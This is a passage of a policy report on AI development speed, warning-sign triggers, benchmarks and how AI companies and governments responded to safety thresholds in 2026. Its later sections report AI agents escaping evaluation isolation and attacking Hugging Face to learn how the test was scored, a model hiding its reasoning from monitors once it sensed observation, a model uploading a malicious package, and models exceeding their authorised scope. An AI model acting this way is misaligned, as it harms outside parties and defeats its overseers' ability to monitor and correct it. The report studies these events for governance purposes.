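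The table shows what these estimates would mean for a danger that was four years away at the old pace. The last row shows the result if the pace is already twice as fast and keeps doubling every year.

| Pace compared with before | Time until the danger |
|---|---|
| The same | 4 years |
| 1.4 times as fast | 2 years 10 months |
| 2 times as fast | 2 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1 year 4 months |
| 2 times as fast, doubling every year | 1 year 3 months |

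A safeguard that takes two years to prepare would be ready early in the first two rows, just in time in the third and too late in the others. The dispute about acceleration matters most for measures that take about one to three years, because a government has time for a six-month measure in every row, and an institution that takes five years to set up would be late even at the old pace. Faster change may also do more harm. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of adjustment rise with speed, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports displaced American workers.

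Faster development also leaves companies less time for their own checks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to find out whether the new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

### Slowing AI to widen the window

A government or company can slow AI development instead of speeding up its own response. This raises *q*, the chance that evidence comes in time, for every measure at once.

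A single pause helps much less than a sustained slowdown. If a danger is two years away, a six-week pause adds six weeks, while halving the pace of progress for the whole period adds two years.

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. When Amodei made his appeal, METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's development.

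Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the more specific commitments in Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, though it can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

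The length of the wait matters because companies now finish models often. METR identified three internal Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October. If each had helped to build the next, a 14-day wait after each one would have added about six weeks in total, and a 90-day wait about nine months. These are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with the older models during each wait.

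Tech Trenches doubts that the voluntary measures mean much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research. Its October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, which the company later presented as a safety measure. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did delay something.

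Independent evaluators inside the companies could check such promises. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says these evaluators are part of Anthropic's commitment to a slower pace, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defends the company's redactions in METR's report, partly because the details could help competitors go faster. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text after their initial training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the results to measure the pace of progress.

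Competition is the main obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its rivals and cost it revenue. A legal waiting period would bind American companies equally but not their Chinese competitors. As long as the president opposes a slowdown, a planner should treat a slowdown as one scenario among several and check that each safeguard would be ready without one.

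## Whether warning signs can be read and acted on

A safeguard that waits for a warning sign works only if someone reads the sign correctly and acts on it. In 2026 AI models reached several preset thresholds, so there is now some evidence about how well such safeguards work.

### What a good trigger needs

A trigger has to be measurable and come early enough to leave time for the response. It should also be hard to game, and everyone should know beforehand what happens when AI reaches it.

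A trigger for tighter AI rules should be measurable and hard for companies to game. If a government promised to tighten its rules "when AI becomes dangerous", officials would argue about whether that had happened, because nobody can measure it. A score of 90% on a biology exam is easy to measure, but a company could train its model on similar questions. A better trigger would be the result of a government trial that compares volunteers who have the model with others who have only a search engine, on a harmless version of the hardest laboratory steps. If those with the model succeeded twice as often, the company would have to restrict it before release.

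The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum of about 80 people from government, industry and research, held at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants wanted signposts based on what AI can do in practice, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of scores on tests like the American law school admission exam. They also suggested watching for a rise in bioweapons activity. AI companies couldn't game that sign, but it would appear very late.

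Even good tests make mistakes. In an invented example, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models but flags 10% of the safe ones. A second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Safe models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 8 | 9 |
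| Either of two tests flags it | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Both tests flag it | 6.4 | 0.9 |

With one test, 9 of 17 alarms are false. Because reviews take little effort, a government could start one when either test flags a model, and restrict the model immediately only when both do. The second test adds little if both tests have the same weakness, for example if a model can distinguish tests from real use.

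### RAND's triggers and indicators

Sarma and colleagues give two triggers for reconsidering a long-timeline plan: AI completing multiweek software projects alone, and AI automating over half of AI research. They also list five areas for governments to follow, most of which bear on a dispute between the expert positions.

| Area | RAND's assessment in early 2026 | What to watch | What it helps to settle |
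|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, or solving new kinds of problem | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Tests that reward reasoning over memory | Whether today's methods are enough for AGI |
| Automation of AI research | Large reported help with programming; people still direct the research | Share of research tasks that AI does | How fast takeoff will be |
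| Economic usefulness | Some workers more productive; no effect yet in national statistics | Use beyond trial projects | How fast AI will spread |
| Spending on computing power | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Whether bigger runs still bring gains | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Security agencies' own tests | When security measures are needed |

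Sarma and colleagues want these indicators to structure regular assessments, and warn against using them as automatic trip wires. A government that follows this advice gives up having a response agreed in advance, but is less exposed to a badly chosen threshold. That protection has some value, since parts of the table went out of date within months.

### How the benchmark results changed

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised patterns help little, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. RAND's table put the best models well below expert level on both. The ARC-AGI-2 entry was doubtful from the start, because the same review records 20 February scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Claude Opus 4.6.

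By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, then declared that tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test can no longer separate the best models.

These results support the scaling maximalists' view of capability. They count most against the more sceptical paradigm shift advocates, whose position implies that AI will keep improving on familiar tests but make little progress on unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence against people who think AGI needs one more invention, because a model can solve puzzles and still be unable to learn a job over several months. These results don't challenge economic sceptics, whose argument is about how fast AI spreads.

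Some sceptics haven't changed their minds. Marcus disputed in September that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, and LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One argument on their side is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on a popular test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. They also report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only when OpenAI announced an earlier model's score. This is a good reason to prefer tests that no company has seen, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

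However, leaked answers can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved, and OpenAI says one of its recent models has begun to resolve open problems in mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test built from unfamiliar environments, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. The sceptics' better argument is that success on tests doesn't show how far a system is from AGI. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

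ARC-AGI-3 also shows how a small choice can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI. A trigger set at 80% would have needed to specify which software to use.

No government appears to have changed a policy because of these scores, even though they are the clearest evidence on RAND's first indicator. That isn't necessarily a failure, because few government decisions depend on how well AI solves puzzles.

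### Where the measurements run out

It is hard to tell whether AI has reached either of RAND's triggers. One involves a two-week software project, which takes a person about 80 working hours. METR publishes the best-known measure of task length, but it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours, a fifth of the project's length, are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Extending the measure would require writing tasks that take weeks and paying skilled people to complete them for comparison.

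RAND's trigger also doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed. METR's 8 May figures included a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and only about three hours at 80%.

Most figures on the automation of research come from the AI companies. Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. Claude had already written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic is well past 50% if the trigger counts code, but only about halfway there if it counts work that AI leads. If the share that Claude leads rises by another 25 points in six months, it will pass 50% around February 2027. A government that wants to use this trigger has little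 time to decide what to count and who should count it.

Models can also distort a test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did something its makers didn't intend in 18.8% of outcomes, compared with 3.4% for Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight. It began to detect when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. Its lower figure may therefore partly reflect awareness of the test. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so monitoring remains useful for now.

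### Perplexity as a shared threshold

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

*log-perplexity* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower value means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on the company's own code. The middle column of the table converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

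| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One advantage of perplexity is that a company can measure it before turning a model into a product. Small differences appear to matter a great deal, so a limit would need a buffer. If OpenAI is right about its last range, a limit of 0.70 would take effect just as the new capabilities began to appear.

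Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks. Reasoning step by step before answering also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Outsiders can't verify the published values, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

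The proposal also lacks an agreed test for lifting the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that permission to pass the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the models, but it still didn't give a figure or say who would judge.

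### What happened at the companies' own thresholds

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a typical if-then commitment. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps thresholds for two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards reduce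 the risk enough.

The first serious test came before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

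The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. The evaluation was supposed to reveal dangerous abilities safely, but it gave the agents an opportunity to use them. Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public code library for the programming language Python (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

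On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a more restricted version two days later. The table lists this with the year's other main decisions, based on the companies' statements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What came before it | What the company did |
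|---|---|---|
| February | Growing competition | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| August | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run |
| Early September | Astra reached the Critical level | OpenAI released it with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| Late September | An agent got past network controls and reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
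| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI shelved its planned October release |
| November | No particular incident | Anthropic postponed training its next model |

Most of these decisions had a downside for the companies. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when Anthropic postponed training, it also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

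### What governments did

The US government first acted before the attack, with an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

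The accord has had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this supports its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, and test whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These evaluators could give governments better evidence than company announcements, although OpenAI decides what access each one needs.

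California took a more forceful route when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. He says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI calls the lawsuit unfair. If the state wins, companies will have a stronger reason to contain their tests, but a court would be judging events many months after they happened.

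In September, OpenAI itself urged Congress to require incident reports, independent assessments and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In October, it told California's governor that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and yearly audits. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant.

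These requests also serve the companies' interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A Mozilla report from September put the best open models, many of them Chinese, a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Expensive tests could protect the American leaders from this competition. A government can account for the conflict of interest by having independent experts choose the thresholds and by keeping the tests affordable for smaller companies.

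### Whether triggers bend or produce action

People who think triggers weaken under competition can cite Anthropic's February policy and OpenAI's release of Astra two days after declaring that the model had reached the company's highest danger level. People with more faith in triggers can reply that OpenAI's framework allows such a release once adequate safeguards are in place, and that OpenAI did restrict the model. Their best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests stopped a planned release before the public could use it.

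Companies made most of the costly decisions after seeing trouble in their own systems. When the danger was still a prediction, Anthropic weakened its promise and OpenAI changed the terms of a release. Anthropic's delay in November is an exception, since no incident prompted it, but it was voluntary rather than required by a threshold.

If this pattern continues, triggers will work best for dangers that first appear on a small scale. Hugging Face could recover from a break-in, and OpenAI could learn from it. A government can't count on being able to recover and learn in the same way from an engineered virus, because the first clear incident might be a pandemic. Triggers for that kind of danger have to rely on tests before release, even though those tests are uncertain and will sometimes hold back a safe model.

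The agreed response is also more likely to be carried out if whoever is responsible for it doesn't lose money by doing so. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A legal trigger that applied to all of them would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage and make it harder for a company to abandon a promise when a rival catches up. But it would still need an evaluator with access to the models and an authority willing to act on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' forum concluded that the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond effectively, and the voluntary accord leaves much of that work to the companies and the auditors they hire.
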